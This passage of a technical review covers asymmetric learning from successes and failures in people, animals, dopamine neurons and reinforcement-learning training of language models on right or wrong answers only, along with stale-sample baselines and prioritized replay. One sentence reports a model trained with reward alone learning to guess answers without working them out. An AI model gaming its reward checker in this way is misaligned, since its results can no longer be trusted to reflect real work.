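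He makes an exception for the inferotemporal cortex, a higher visual area that seems to help direct attention. He thinks it receives its own reward signal, which rises when something scary or exciting happens, so it would be rewarded for spotting a lion.

### Choosing what to look at

Accurate perception can still lead to biased beliefs, because looking is an action that reward can train. Alexander imagines a yellowish blob at the edge of someone's vision. Most people would turn to look, even though doing so might ruin their day. Yet the same people may put off opening their budgeting program because they suspect they owe tax.

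In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes calls this a loophole. Nobody keeps opening an empty wallet and expecting to find it full of cash, because looking inside corrects the belief. But someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news of violent socialists and read the first 50 stories. The person's predictive model then learns correctly from a biased sample. This rarely happens with beliefs about whether there is an umbrella in one's bag, because a person who is wrong soon gets wet in the rain. It is more common in politics, where a wrong belief does the believer little harm.

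Attention doesn't always follow desire, though. A parent whose child is late home may imagine one accident after another while wanting none of them to have happened. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, with anxiety keeping the parent's mind on the subject however unpleasant the thoughts are.

Experiments on motivated perception, the idea that people see what they want to see, give this account some support. The main difficulty is separating what people see from what they say they see. In *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) asked 20 participants to follow two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and say which was faster. In one block of trials, correctly naming one dot paid ten cents and correctly naming the other paid one cent. Eye movements tend to follow perceived speed, so a change in perception should have affected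 them as well as the answers. The answers shifted by 1.75 towards the dot that paid more, but the eye movements shifted by 0.04 in the same units, which was indistinguishable from zero.

In another of their experiments, 60 participants looked for digits hidden in visual noise at two locations. They received points equal to the value of each digit they found, and one location usually had the higher digits. On average, participants looked 0.3 degrees closer to that location. They also seemed a little better at detecting digits there, but the difference was just short of statistical significance and disappeared once the researchers accounted for where each person had looked.

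Gaze also affected what people saw in ambiguous pictures. When 16 participants watched images such as the drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit, their gaze usually began to move about a third of a second before they reported a change in what they saw. In a separate test, 24 participants had to keep their eyes on one spot in a blend of a face and a house. When they looked between the face's eyes, the face needed to make up 43% of the blend to look as strong as the house, compared with 49% when they looked at part of the house.

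Neither experiment with ambiguous pictures paid participants to see a particular thing, so Wolf and colleagues had to infer that reward affects perception by changing where people look. The experiments also tested short-term effects, whereas the lion argument is about how a lifetime of rewards would train the visual cortex.

Other researchers believe that motivation does affect perception. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* reviews evidence that motivation biases perception and action through distinct brain systems. In one brain-scanning experiment, 30 people judged whether a blended image contained more face or more scene after a teammate or opponent had bet on the answer. The bets paid out according to the actual image, so participants could only lose money by answering wrongly. They still leaned towards the answer they hoped for, and brain activity specific to faces or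 scenes shifted in the same direction.

However, if hoping to see a face makes people look at its eyes, activity specific to faces would rise even if perception were unbiased. The experiment also relied on a model in which evidence for each answer accumulates over time. In this model, a head start for one answer counts as a bias in responding, and faster accumulation counts as a bias in perception. The experiment found both. Wolf and colleagues reply that a changing response bias can also look like faster accumulation. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* similarly found that manipulations of perception and manipulations of decisions affected the same parameter of such a model.

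Desire can also influence when people stop looking for evidence. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, paid participants to judge accurately whether they were in a good state, with more rewards than losses, or a bad one. Participants couldn't change which state they were in. They still stopped collecting evidence sooner when it pointed to the good state, and they needed a smaller share of the evidence to support that judgement than they needed to judge the state bad. A second group showed the same bias.

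### What unequal learning rates do to values

A learner that chooses actions by their values can treat good and bad surprises differently by giving each its own learning rate:

V ← V + α₊δ if δ is positive

V ← V + α₋δ if δ is negative

Suppose α₊ is 0.3 and α₋ is 0.1, and an option pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. The value stops drifting when its average rise equals its average fall:

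0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.1 × V

This gives V = 0.75, although the option is worth only 0.5 on average. More experience doesn't correct the error, because 0.75 is where the rule settles. For an option that pays with probability p, the general result is

V = α₊p / [α₊p + α₋(1 − p)]

| Chance of being paid 1 | Equal rates | 0.3 for good, 0.1 for bad | 0.1 for good, 0.3 for bad |
|---|---|---|---|
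| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The optimistic learner, in the third column, overestimates every option. But it judges the two poorest options to be 0.18 apart, when the real difference is 0.10, which makes the better one easier to pick out. It judges the two richest to be only 0.04 apart. The pessimistic learner has the opposite pattern.

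The size of the gap matters when choices are noisy. In a common model of choice, a learner picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5 × gap)), where 5 sets how consistently it follows its values. With a gap of 0.10, a learner picks the better option 62% of the time. The optimist does so 71% of the time in the poor setting, but only 55% in the rich one. A learner that always took the higher-valued option would gain nothing from the wider gap, because the ranking is the same.

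Romain Cazé and Matthijs van der Meer analysed these cases in 2013 and concluded that optimism helps where rewards are rare and pessimism where they are common. They suggested that a learner could adjust its two rates to suit its surroundings. In an earlier conference abstract, *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes* (2010), they had linked unequal learning rates to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and to optimism bias.

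The ranking is less reliable when options differ in risk. The learned value of a certain payment of 0.6 settles at 0.6 whatever the learning rates are. The optimist values a gamble worth only 0.5 at 0.75, so it prefers the gamble to the payment. The pessimist values the same gamble at 0.25 and would turn it down for a certain 0.3. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites a 2012 study by Yael Niv and colleagues in which people with a higher learning rate for bad surprises tended to avoid risk, and those with a higher rate for good surprises tended to seek it.

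An extremely optimistic learner ignores bad surprises, as a language model does when trained only on right answers. If α₋, the learning rate for bad surprises, is zero, the estimated value of any option that sometimes gives a reward rises towards 1, whether the reward comes 10% or 90% of the time.

The best balance also depends on how often the world changes. In the simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, learners with a low learning rate for bad surprises tended to gain more reward when the options stayed the same. When the options changed, higher rates were better, especially for bad surprises. A learner whose favourite option stops giving rewards has to learn from the disappointments that follow in order to switch.

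People seem able to adjust how much they learn from good and bad outcomes. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments*, researchers independently varied how changeable the good and bad outcomes were. A changeable outcome carries more information about what will happen next, and participants learned more from whichever kind was more informative. Someone who learned mostly from losses might look pessimistic to an observer, even when the losses were the better guide.

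### Positivity and confirmation in human choices

People often give more weight to good news than bad when they revise their expectations about their own lives. Germain Lefebvre, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues tested whether this was specific to such beliefs or part of a more basic bias in learning. In experiments published in 2017, they asked people to choose repeatedly between two abstract symbols. Each symbol had a 25% or 75% chance of paying half a euro. When a symbol didn't pay, 50 participants won nothing and another 35 lost half a euro.

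In both groups, learning rates were higher on average for positive prediction errors than for negative ones. The effect was clearest when both symbols had the same chance of paying. Optimistic learners still developed a strong preference for one of them, because an early win raised their estimate of its value and later disappointments hardly lowered it.

A second set of experiments tested whether people simply prefer good news. One group of 20 saw only the result of the symbol they chose, while another 20 also saw what the other symbol would have paid. People learned more from good news about the chosen symbol, but more from bad news about the rejected one. Both tendencies support the choice the person had made, so the researchers called them a confirmation bias. In 2020 Valérian Chambon, Palminteri and colleagues reported that the bias disappeared when a computer made the choice.

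Such a bias can help a learner whose choices are noisy. It exaggerates the difference in value between a chosen option and a rejected one, which makes the learner less likely to switch by accident. In stable tasks, this benefit can outweigh the harm from inaccurate values.

The main statistical objection is that people may repeat a choice out of habit, whatever the outcome. Suppose a symbol valued at 0.5 gives no reward. With a learning rate of 0.3 its value falls to 0.35, and with a rate of 0.1 it falls only to 0.45, so the second learner is more likely to choose it again. If the equation has no separate term for habit, it can fit habitual repetition only with a lower learning rate for bad surprises. Researchers can therefore mistake habit for optimistic learning.

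Kentaro Katahira demonstrated this problem in simulations published in 2018. Three years later, he and Michiyo Sugawara fitted a model with both habit and unequal learning rates to data from a web-based experiment, and habit explained the choices better. They also reanalysed two earlier datasets, and the asymmetry remained in only one. Palminteri replied in 2023 by reanalysing nine experiments, and the confirmation bias remained after he allowed for gradually formed habits. The bias is probably real in some tasks, but models without a term for habit are likely to overestimate it.

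*Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* (April 2026) still describes higher learning rates for good surprises as a common finding. In *Separating Probability and Reversal Learning in a Novel Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task for Mice*, ten mice had higher learning rates for bad surprises on average, as estimated by a model that included habit. But the rates for bad surprises varied widely, and some mice did not fit the pattern. A high rate for bad surprises is useful in tasks like this one, where the better of two options sometimes switches.

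### How salience can shift the balance

A signal that carries no reward can change how much an animal learns from losses. In *Audiovisual cues must be predictable and win-paired to drive risky choice*, rats played different versions of a gambling task. They had a lower learning rate for losses when lights and sounds accompanied wins than when they accompanied losses. The rate was in between when there were no lights and sounds or when they came at random. Across the versions, rats that learned less from losses also ended up making riskier choices. The flashing lights of a casino may therefore encourage gambling partly by reducing how much people learn from their losses.

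In *Early Salience Signals Predict Interindividual Asymmetry in Decision Accuracy*, Westwood and Philiastides (2024) looked for a related effect in people's brain waves and pupil size. The 33 participants chose between two symbols, one with a 70% chance of a good result and the other with a 30% chance. The better symbol changed about every 20 trials. A good result meant winning 25 pence in some blocks and not losing 25 pence in others.

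The researchers focused on an early brain signal that appears about 220 milliseconds after the result and had previously been linked to salience. In the 26 participants with usable recordings of both kinds, the difference in these signals between winning and losing blocks predicted how much a person's accuracy differed between the blocks. The researchers suggest that salience adjusts how strongly each result changes a value. But the evidence is a correlation, and every participant began with a winning block, so practice could account for some of the difference between blocks.

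### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Neurons could also differ in how fast they learn from good and bad surprises. A learner that keeps only an average can't tell a certain payment of 0.5 from a gamble that pays 1 or nothing with equal chances, but three neurons with different biases can. One that learns equally from both kinds of surprise settles at 0.5 for either option. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles at 0.5 for the certain payment and 0.75 for the gamble, and one with the opposite bias settles at 0.5 and 0.25. The spread in the neurons' values for the gamble shows that it is risky. With many neurons and a range of biases, the brain could reconstruct the whole distribution of rewards. Machine learning researchers call this approach distributional reinforcement learning, and it has improved the performance of artificial agents.

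In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard looked for this arrangement in recordings of dopamine neurons from mice that received rewards of seven sizes. According to the theory, the same reward should be better than predicted for some neurons and worse for others. If a mouse receives 0.6 after the gamble's cue, a neuron with a prediction of 0.75 has an error of −0.15 and should fire less, while one with a prediction of 0.25 has an error of +0.35 and should fire more. The neurons did switch from firing less to firing more at different reward sizes. Those that switched at larger rewards also tended to respond more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones, as unequal learning would require. The researchers could reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards the mice had received from the neurons' responses.

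If the theory is right, a single dopamine neuron can be biased without the whole population being biased, and a burst from one neuron doesn't show that the outcome was better than the average expectation. Dopamine neurons could differ for other reasons, but the theory, unlike random variation, predicts that their biases and turning points should be related.

Adam Lowet and colleagues (2025) looked for the stored distribution in the striatum. They trained mice with odours that predicted rewards with the same average but different amounts of variation. Striatal neurons encoded the variation as well as the average. When they destroyed the dopamine supply there, the code for variation became disorganised but the code for the average remained. D1 neurons mostly represented the upper end of the distribution, and D2 neurons mostly represented the lower end.

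This division fits other evidence that the two cell types contribute differently to learning from good and bad outcomes. D2 receptors are well suited to detecting dips in dopamine. In *Nucleus accumbens DRD2 receptor agonism attenuates escape behavior*, Côté, Grafelman and colleagues (2026) masked those dips with quinpirole, a drug that activates the receptors directly. Their 21 rats could stop a loud noise for ten seconds by poking their noses into a hole. Rats that received the drug in the accumbens escaped the noise less often than the others, and the difference lasted for three days after treatment ended. Côté and colleagues think the drug either made the noise less unpleasant or stopped the rats from learning from it. They also mention a rival view in which D1 and D2 neurons together signal salience.

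A learner might benefit from having two systems, one that learns faster from good surprises and one that learns faster from bad ones. *Opponent Learning with Different Representations in the Cortico-Basal Ganglia Circuits* simulated a learner that had to find rewards as their locations changed. One system judged each place by where it tended to lead, and the other learned about each place separately. The learner did well when the first system learned four times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones and the second did the reverse.

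### The hot-stove effect

In all these calculations the learner keeps sampling every option, but real learners stop choosing options they dislike. Jerker Denrell and James March described the consequence in 2001 and named it the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one. The cat is right to avoid hot stoves, but because it avoids all stoves, it can't find out that most are safe.

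The effect can occur even when the learner learns equally from good and bad outcomes. Suppose a familiar café is always worth 0.5, and a new one is worth 1 on 60% of visits and 0 on the rest. A customer starts with the correct expectation of 0.6 for the new café, uses a learning rate of 0.3 for both good and bad surprises, and always goes to the café with the higher expected value. If the first visit is bad, the customer's estimate for the new café falls to 0.42 and they never go back. So 40% of customers reject the better café after one visit, and others reject it after later disappointments. A customer who overvalues the new café after a good first visit will return and eventually correct the mistake.

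With a lower learning rate for bad surprises, the customer gives the new café more chances. At a rate of 0.1, one bad visit lowers the café's value only to 0.54, and it takes a second bad visit to bring the value below 0.5. The customer has a 16% chance of starting with two bad visits and leaving. A biased rule for updating values can therefore lead to better choices by compensating for the bias in what the learner gets to see.

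Occasional exploration and learning from other people's visits deal with the cause more directly. In the confirmation experiments, participants could see what the rejected symbol would have paid, which should have protected them from the hot-stove effect. But they learned least from good news about that symbol, so they lost some of the protection.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Some mistakes are so harmful that an animal should act to avoid them even when they are unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rustle in the grass is a predator. Fleeing uses 1 unit of energy, and staying when there is a predator does as much harm as losing 100 units. The average loss from staying is 5 units, so the animal should flee even though there will be no predator 95% of the time. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because a good smoke detector also gives many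 false alarms. The animal can still estimate the chance of a predator correctly at 5%, as long as it gives enough weight to the harm when it chooses.

The right weight for a fatal outcome includes everything the animal would lose by dying. If one feeding ground provides 10 units of food a day with a 1% daily risk of death, and another provides 6 units safely, the dangerous ground provides more food on an average day (9.9 units to 6). Over a year, though, an animal that feeds there has less than a 3% chance of surviving and collects about 965 units on average, compared with 2,190 at the safe ground.

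Raising the learning rate for bad surprises can't help animals learn to avoid a deadly place, because an animal killed there can't learn from the outcome. The survivors have had only good outcomes there, so the value they assign to the place keeps rising. They need another source of information, such as an inborn fear or the sight of another animal's death. An artificial learner can also practise on stored or simulated disasters more often than they really occur.

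A high learning rate for bad surprises is more useful after a near miss, when an animal escapes with a scratch but may not be as lucky next time. It should stay away after one encounter rather than wait for enough encounters to estimate the average outcome reliably. But if the scratch came only from a thorn, the animal won't discover that the place is safe, because it no longer goes there. This is known as the hot-stove effect.

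## Language models trained only on right answers or only on wrong ones

People and animals can learn at different rates from their successes and their failures. In the extreme case, a learner ignores one or the other entirely. Researchers can test this case directly in language models by leaving either successes or failures out of the training.

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a maths or programming problem several times, and a program checks each result. A right answer usually gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in right solutions and lowers it for those in wrong ones, so the reward acts directly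 on the model's policy, which is the set of probabilities it gives to tokens.

### Splitting the reward in two

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is fairly small and was already good at maths. In training, it made eight attempts at each of 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The researchers also trained copies with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use both right and wrong answers.

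They then tested each copy on new MATH problems and on two American contests, AIME 2025 and the easier AMC23. The table shows the percentage of problems each copy solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 | AIME, 256 | AMC, 1 | AMC, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
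| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The copy trained on wrong answers nearly matched the standard methods on a single attempt, although it was never rewarded for being right. The copy trained on right answers also did well on one attempt but gained little from further tries. On MATH, it fell behind the original model by the fourth attempt (81.6% against 83.7%). Training had concentrated its probability on a few solutions, so later attempts mostly repeated earlier ones. Entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread, fell quickly in this copy but stayed close to the original level in the copy trained on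 wrong answers.

The AIME results are less reliable than the MATH results. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 43.3% is three problems.

The last row of the table shows Weighted-REINFORCE, the method Zhu and colleagues propose. It gives +0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It matched the best single-attempt score on MATH and kept almost all of the original model's success over 256 attempts.

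In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, which lets it reason at length, switched off. Training on wrong answers alone brought its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached in thinking mode, while training on right answers alone lowered its MATH scores. The model already had the skill, and rewarding its usual way of answering seems to have kept the model from using it.

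### What happens to three answers

A small example shows why the two kinds of training differ. Suppose a model can continue a solution in three ways, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first is wrong and the other two are right. Each probability comes from a score, and raising an option's score makes that option more probable relative to the others. When the model tries an option with probability p and gets reward R, the usual update changes that option's score by R × (1 − p). It changes the score of each other option by −R × q, where q is that other option's probability.

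| | First (wrong) | Second (right) | Third (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Score change if the second is rewarded | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Score change if the first is punished | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Rewarding the second option lowers the score of every other option, including the third, which is also right. Punishing the first raises the scores of the other two, and the second option's score rises three times as much as the third's because the model already assigned it three times the probability. Zhu and colleagues derive the same pattern for single tokens, except that each change is also multiplied by the probability of the sampled token.

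An option's probability can rise even as its score falls. If the step were a tenth as large, rewarding the second option would make the third very slightly more probable, because the first option's score would fall much more than the third's. Repeated rewards for the second would still push the third's probability toward zero.

Punishment also weakens as the model's confidence in a token rises. If a wrong solution contains a token to which the model gave a 99% probability, such as a routine piece of grammar, the penalty lowers that token's score by only 0.01. This protects both what the model has already learned and any mistakes it makes with high confidence.

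Averaged over everything the model might try, however, the two kinds of training are identical. Rewarding right answers changes the three scores by

0.3 × (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) + 0.1 × (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) = (−0.24, +0.18, +0.06)

and punishing wrong ones changes them by

0.6 × (−0.4, +0.3, +0.1) = (−0.24, +0.18, +0.06).

On average, training only on right answers and training only on wrong ones push a model in the same direction, because making right answers more likely is the same as making wrong ones less likely. The differences in the experiments must therefore come from how real training departs from that average. A real run uses eight attempts at a problem and makes several updates before collecting new ones. If one right solution happens to come up early, rewarding it makes it more likely to come up again, at the expense of right solutions that didn't. Once the model solves a problem every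 time, training on right answers keeps making its most likely solution even more likely, whereas training on wrong answers no longer changes the model because there are none to train on.

Both halves are also signed rewards. A learner that gets −1 for wrong answers and nothing for right ones still has a score on which right is better than wrong. An unsigned signal would treat all three options alike, and if each attempt earned +1 the average change would be

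0.6 × (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1) + 0.3 × (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) + 0.1 × (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) = (0, 0, 0).

So these experiments can show whether successes and failures deserve equal weight. They can't show that a learner could manage without a direction.

### Where pure punishment fails

Zhu and colleagues found that the model trained only on wrong answers got noticeably worse after hundreds of updates, while the model trained with Weighted-REINFORCE did not. Even a small reward for right answers seems to keep training stable.

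A second problem, which follows from the three-option example, is that punishment shifts probability to answers the model was already likely to give. This helps only if one of those answers is right. If the right answer has a probability of 0.001, punishing the first option raises the right answer's score by 0.001, while a wrong option with a probability of 0.3 gains 0.3.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on maths and on logic puzzles that were very hard for both models. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved on MATH500 (500 MATH problems) and on the SynLogic puzzles.

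| Training | Qwen, maths | Qwen, puzzles | Llama, maths | Llama, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Both halves | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Right answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, penalising wrong answers alone did not help. Rewarding right answers did, because it directly makes a rare success more likely once the model happens to produce one. Wu and colleagues conclude that penalising wrong answers alone works only where a model is already capable. They count maths among Llama's weak areas, yet the method helped there too, perhaps because a model that solves a third of the problems already produces enough right answers to replace the wrong ones.

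The same experiments raise a doubt about results on Qwen models in general. When Wu and colleagues gave out rewards at random, Qwen's maths score still rose from 40.8% to 57.5%. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so some of the gain from any training on this model may come from bringing out abilities it already had. Training on wrong answers reached 68.7%, well above the 57.5% from random rewards, so its signal probably contributed.

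The original result has replicated only in part. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the split between right and wrong answers on three models. On a maths version of Qwen2.5, training on either half helped, but training on both worked better. A model that had already learned to reason from another model's solutions got worse when trained on either half alone. The third, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in a different way with each half. With punishment alone, probability kept shifting from likely tokens to unlikely ones until the model produced garbled characters. With reward alone, it learned to guess answers without working them out.

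Punishment can also make good steps less likely. The checker grades only the final result, so a solution with nine sound steps and one slip gets −1 on every token. *ResRL* (2026) points out that this makes the sound steps less likely in right solutions as well. Its method finds the part of a wrong solution's internal representation that overlaps with right ones, and punishes only the remainder. The risk of suppressing sound steps should be greatest for near misses, which share the most with right solutions. But near misses also seem to be the most useful failures. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from them than from random errors, and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions.

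Outside maths, each kind of training does better on different measures. *EAPO* (2026) compared training only on good answers with training only on bad ones, using open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. Another language model, acting as judge, gave the version trained on good answers 0.783 and the version trained on bad answers 0.544. The second version did better on wording overlap and relevance. It had learned what to avoid, but not precisely what a good answer looks like.

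### Learning from an older model's answers

So far the model has learned from its own latest attempts, but large training runs often have to use older ones. Some machines write solutions while others update the model, and checking a solution can take minutes or even hours, so by the time a reward arrives, it is for a solution written by an older version of the model.

With stale samples, a model keeps being punished for an option it now rarely chooses. Suppose the older version chose the wrong first option 60% of the time, and training has since cut its probability to 0.01. With fresh samples, the model would choose it once in a hundred attempts and rarely be punished for it. In the old samples, it still makes up 60% of the attempts, and each one lowers its score by a further 0.99. By contrast, once the second option has reached a probability of 0.99, another reward raises its score by only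 0.01.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the mathematical reason. The update is based on the logarithm of an answer's probability, which can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. Training can therefore keep improving its objective by making one old mistake less and less likely, and the ever larger changes eventually wreck the model. A common correction multiplies each sample by its current probability divided by its old one, which would reduce the penalty in the example to about a sixtieth. But these ratios can vary so much that they make learning erratic.

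In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler remedy, which is to subtract a baseline V from every reward r, so that an answer's weight is r − V. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a baseline of 0 means learning only from right answers and a baseline of 1 means learning only from wrong ones. The baseline doesn't affect the average update when the samples come from the current policy, but it changes the final policy when they come from an older one.

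Their formula for the end point applies to the three options. The average reward of the old samples is 0.4, because 40% of them are right.

| Baseline | First (wrong) | Second (right) | Third (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Every row gives only right answers, but the higher baselines eliminate the rarer one. With more options, the policy can keep many of them while the baseline is below the average reward, but it usually collapses onto a single choice once the baseline reaches that level. Arnal and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 100 options and an average reward of 0.54. Once the baseline passed 0.54, the learner settled on an option that wasn't the best, and 40 further rounds of training couldn't correct this because it never tried another. A very low baseline, however, makes learning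 slow.

The researchers then trained Llama and Qwen models on MATH. An older copy of each model wrote the solutions, and they updated that copy only once every 250 training updates. The baseline was the average reward of the eight attempts at a problem, plus a small shift. Training collapsed in all seven runs of the larger Llama model with no shift, and was more stable in seven runs with a shift of −0.1. This shift changes the weights only slightly. Rewards were +1 and −1, so with two right answers out of eight the average is −0.5, and the shift moves the weight of a right answer from +1.5 to +1.6 and that of a wrong one from −0.5 to −0.4.

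This explains why Zhu and colleagues favour failures and Arnal and colleagues favour successes. A model is still likely to make its latest mistakes, but it may no longer make those of an older version.

Lowering the baseline by 0.1 is the same as adding 0.1 to the weight of every old sample, right or wrong. Both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interpret this addition as imitation of the older model. The added term would average out to zero if the samples came from the current model, as it did for the three options, but with old samples it pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour and keeps it from drifting too far, while the reward still determines the direction of learning.

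The shifted baseline had mixed results in an outside test. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), it averaged 48.4% over seven maths benchmarks with stale samples, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%) but lower on AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5% on the last). A possible reason, given in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, is that remedies of this kind work by partly ignoring failures, which limits how much the model can learn from old samples. *ASymPO* (2026) instead tries to restore the balance between right and wrong answers. It attributes the instability to the two entering the update at different scales, so that weights meant to cancel no longer do.

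### How much weight each half should get

"Equal weight" can mean the same weight for each answer or the same total weight for right and wrong answers. If a model gets two of eight attempts right, rewards of +1 and −1 weight each answer equally, but the totals are +2 and −6. The simplest version of GRPO makes the totals equal in size by subtracting the average reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, for totals of +1.5 and −1.5. The average serves as the expected reward, so these weights are reward prediction errors. A right answer counts for more on a hard problem than on an easy one because the average is lower.

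Tang and colleagues varied the weights given to right and wrong answers when training the maths version of Qwen2.5, and found that the ratio between the weights mattered much more than their size. Of the ratios they tried, giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best on problems held back from training. Weighted-REINFORCE reduces the weight of right answers much further, to one-tenth that of wrong ones. Tang and colleagues tested their ratio on only one model.

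The best balance may also change during training. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. Favouring successes made the models' answers less varied, as before. Favouring failures led to fast early progress that later stalled or reversed. Their explanation is that right programs resemble one another while wrong ones fail in many unrelated ways. When training combines many failures, most of their effects on the model cancel out, leaving little beyond a general push against text that isn't code.

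They recommend a balanced start, with more weight on failures late in training. Zhu and colleagues had suggested nearly the reverse, using punishment alone as a warm-up before ordinary training, but hadn't tested it. The 2026 method adjusts the balance automatically based on the model's entropy and success rate. In the smaller model, it reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 updates sooner than the best fixed weighting did.

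Equal totals are therefore a reasonable default, especially on tasks the model can barely do, but these results don't show that they are the best choice. The right balance also depends on how the model will be used. Rewarding successes too heavily can narrow the model to a few reliable solutions and remove the unusual ones. This does little harm if the user will read only one answer, but a user who can run 256 attempts through a checker needs the unusual solutions too.

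## Replay of surprising experience and separate danger signals

Many artificial agents depend on old samples, although these can ruin the training of a language model. Playing a game or moving a robot is slow, so these agents store their experiences and learn from each one several times, a method called experience replay. Each stored experience records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation for one step. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, kept its last million steps and replayed each one about eight times, picking them at random.

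*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that replays surprising experiences more often. Each experience's priority is the absolute value of its temporal-difference error, |δ|, as in the Pearce-Hall rule. An experience can therefore get high priority whether its outcome was better or worse than expected. The sign of the error still determines whether the value estimate rises or falls.

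### Choosing what to replay

The probability of replaying experience i is

P(i) = p(i)^α / Σ p(k)^α, where p = |δ| + ε

The sum covers every experience in the memory. α is an exponent, not a learning rate, and ε is a small constant that gives even a perfectly predicted experience some chance of being replayed. If two experiences have errors of +1 and −4, the agent replays the second about four times as often as the first when α is 1, about twice as often when α is 0.5, and equally often when α is 0. The agent recalculates the error at each replay, so an experience loses priority once the agent has learned from it.

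Prioritized replay helps most when useful experiences are rare. Schaul and colleagues built a test in which an agent had to choose the right one of two actions several times in a row to get a reward, and one mistake ended the attempt. With ten choices, random play succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, so random replay seldom returns to the one success among so many failures. With prioritized replay, the agent learned the task in far fewer updates.

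They also considered a signed version that favours positive errors, reasoning that an attempt can go worse than expected in many ways but better in only one. Preliminary experiments with it were inconclusive.

Frequent replay distorts the averages that the agent is trying to learn, because some outcomes now appear more often than they really happened. A correction called importance sampling multiplies each update by a weight:

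w = [1 / (N × P(i))]^β

N is the number of stored experiences. When β is 1, an experience that the agent replays 100 times as often as another gets one-hundredth the weight. The average update then has the same direction as under random replay, but the agent takes many small steps instead of a few large ones, which suits neural networks. Schaul and colleagues began with a partial correction and raised β to 1 by the end of training. They suspected a small bias would do little harm while the policy was still changing.

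Adding prioritized replay to DQN improved its score on 41 of 49 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the median rose from 48% to 106%. With a stronger program, Double DQN, the median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128%, and the version with prioritized replay matched the original's median score after 38% of the training time.

### When a rare disaster counts too often

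The correction matters because an unsigned priority can change which actions the agent prefers. Suppose an action gives a reward of +1 in 99% of trials and −100 in the other 1%. Its true average reward is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

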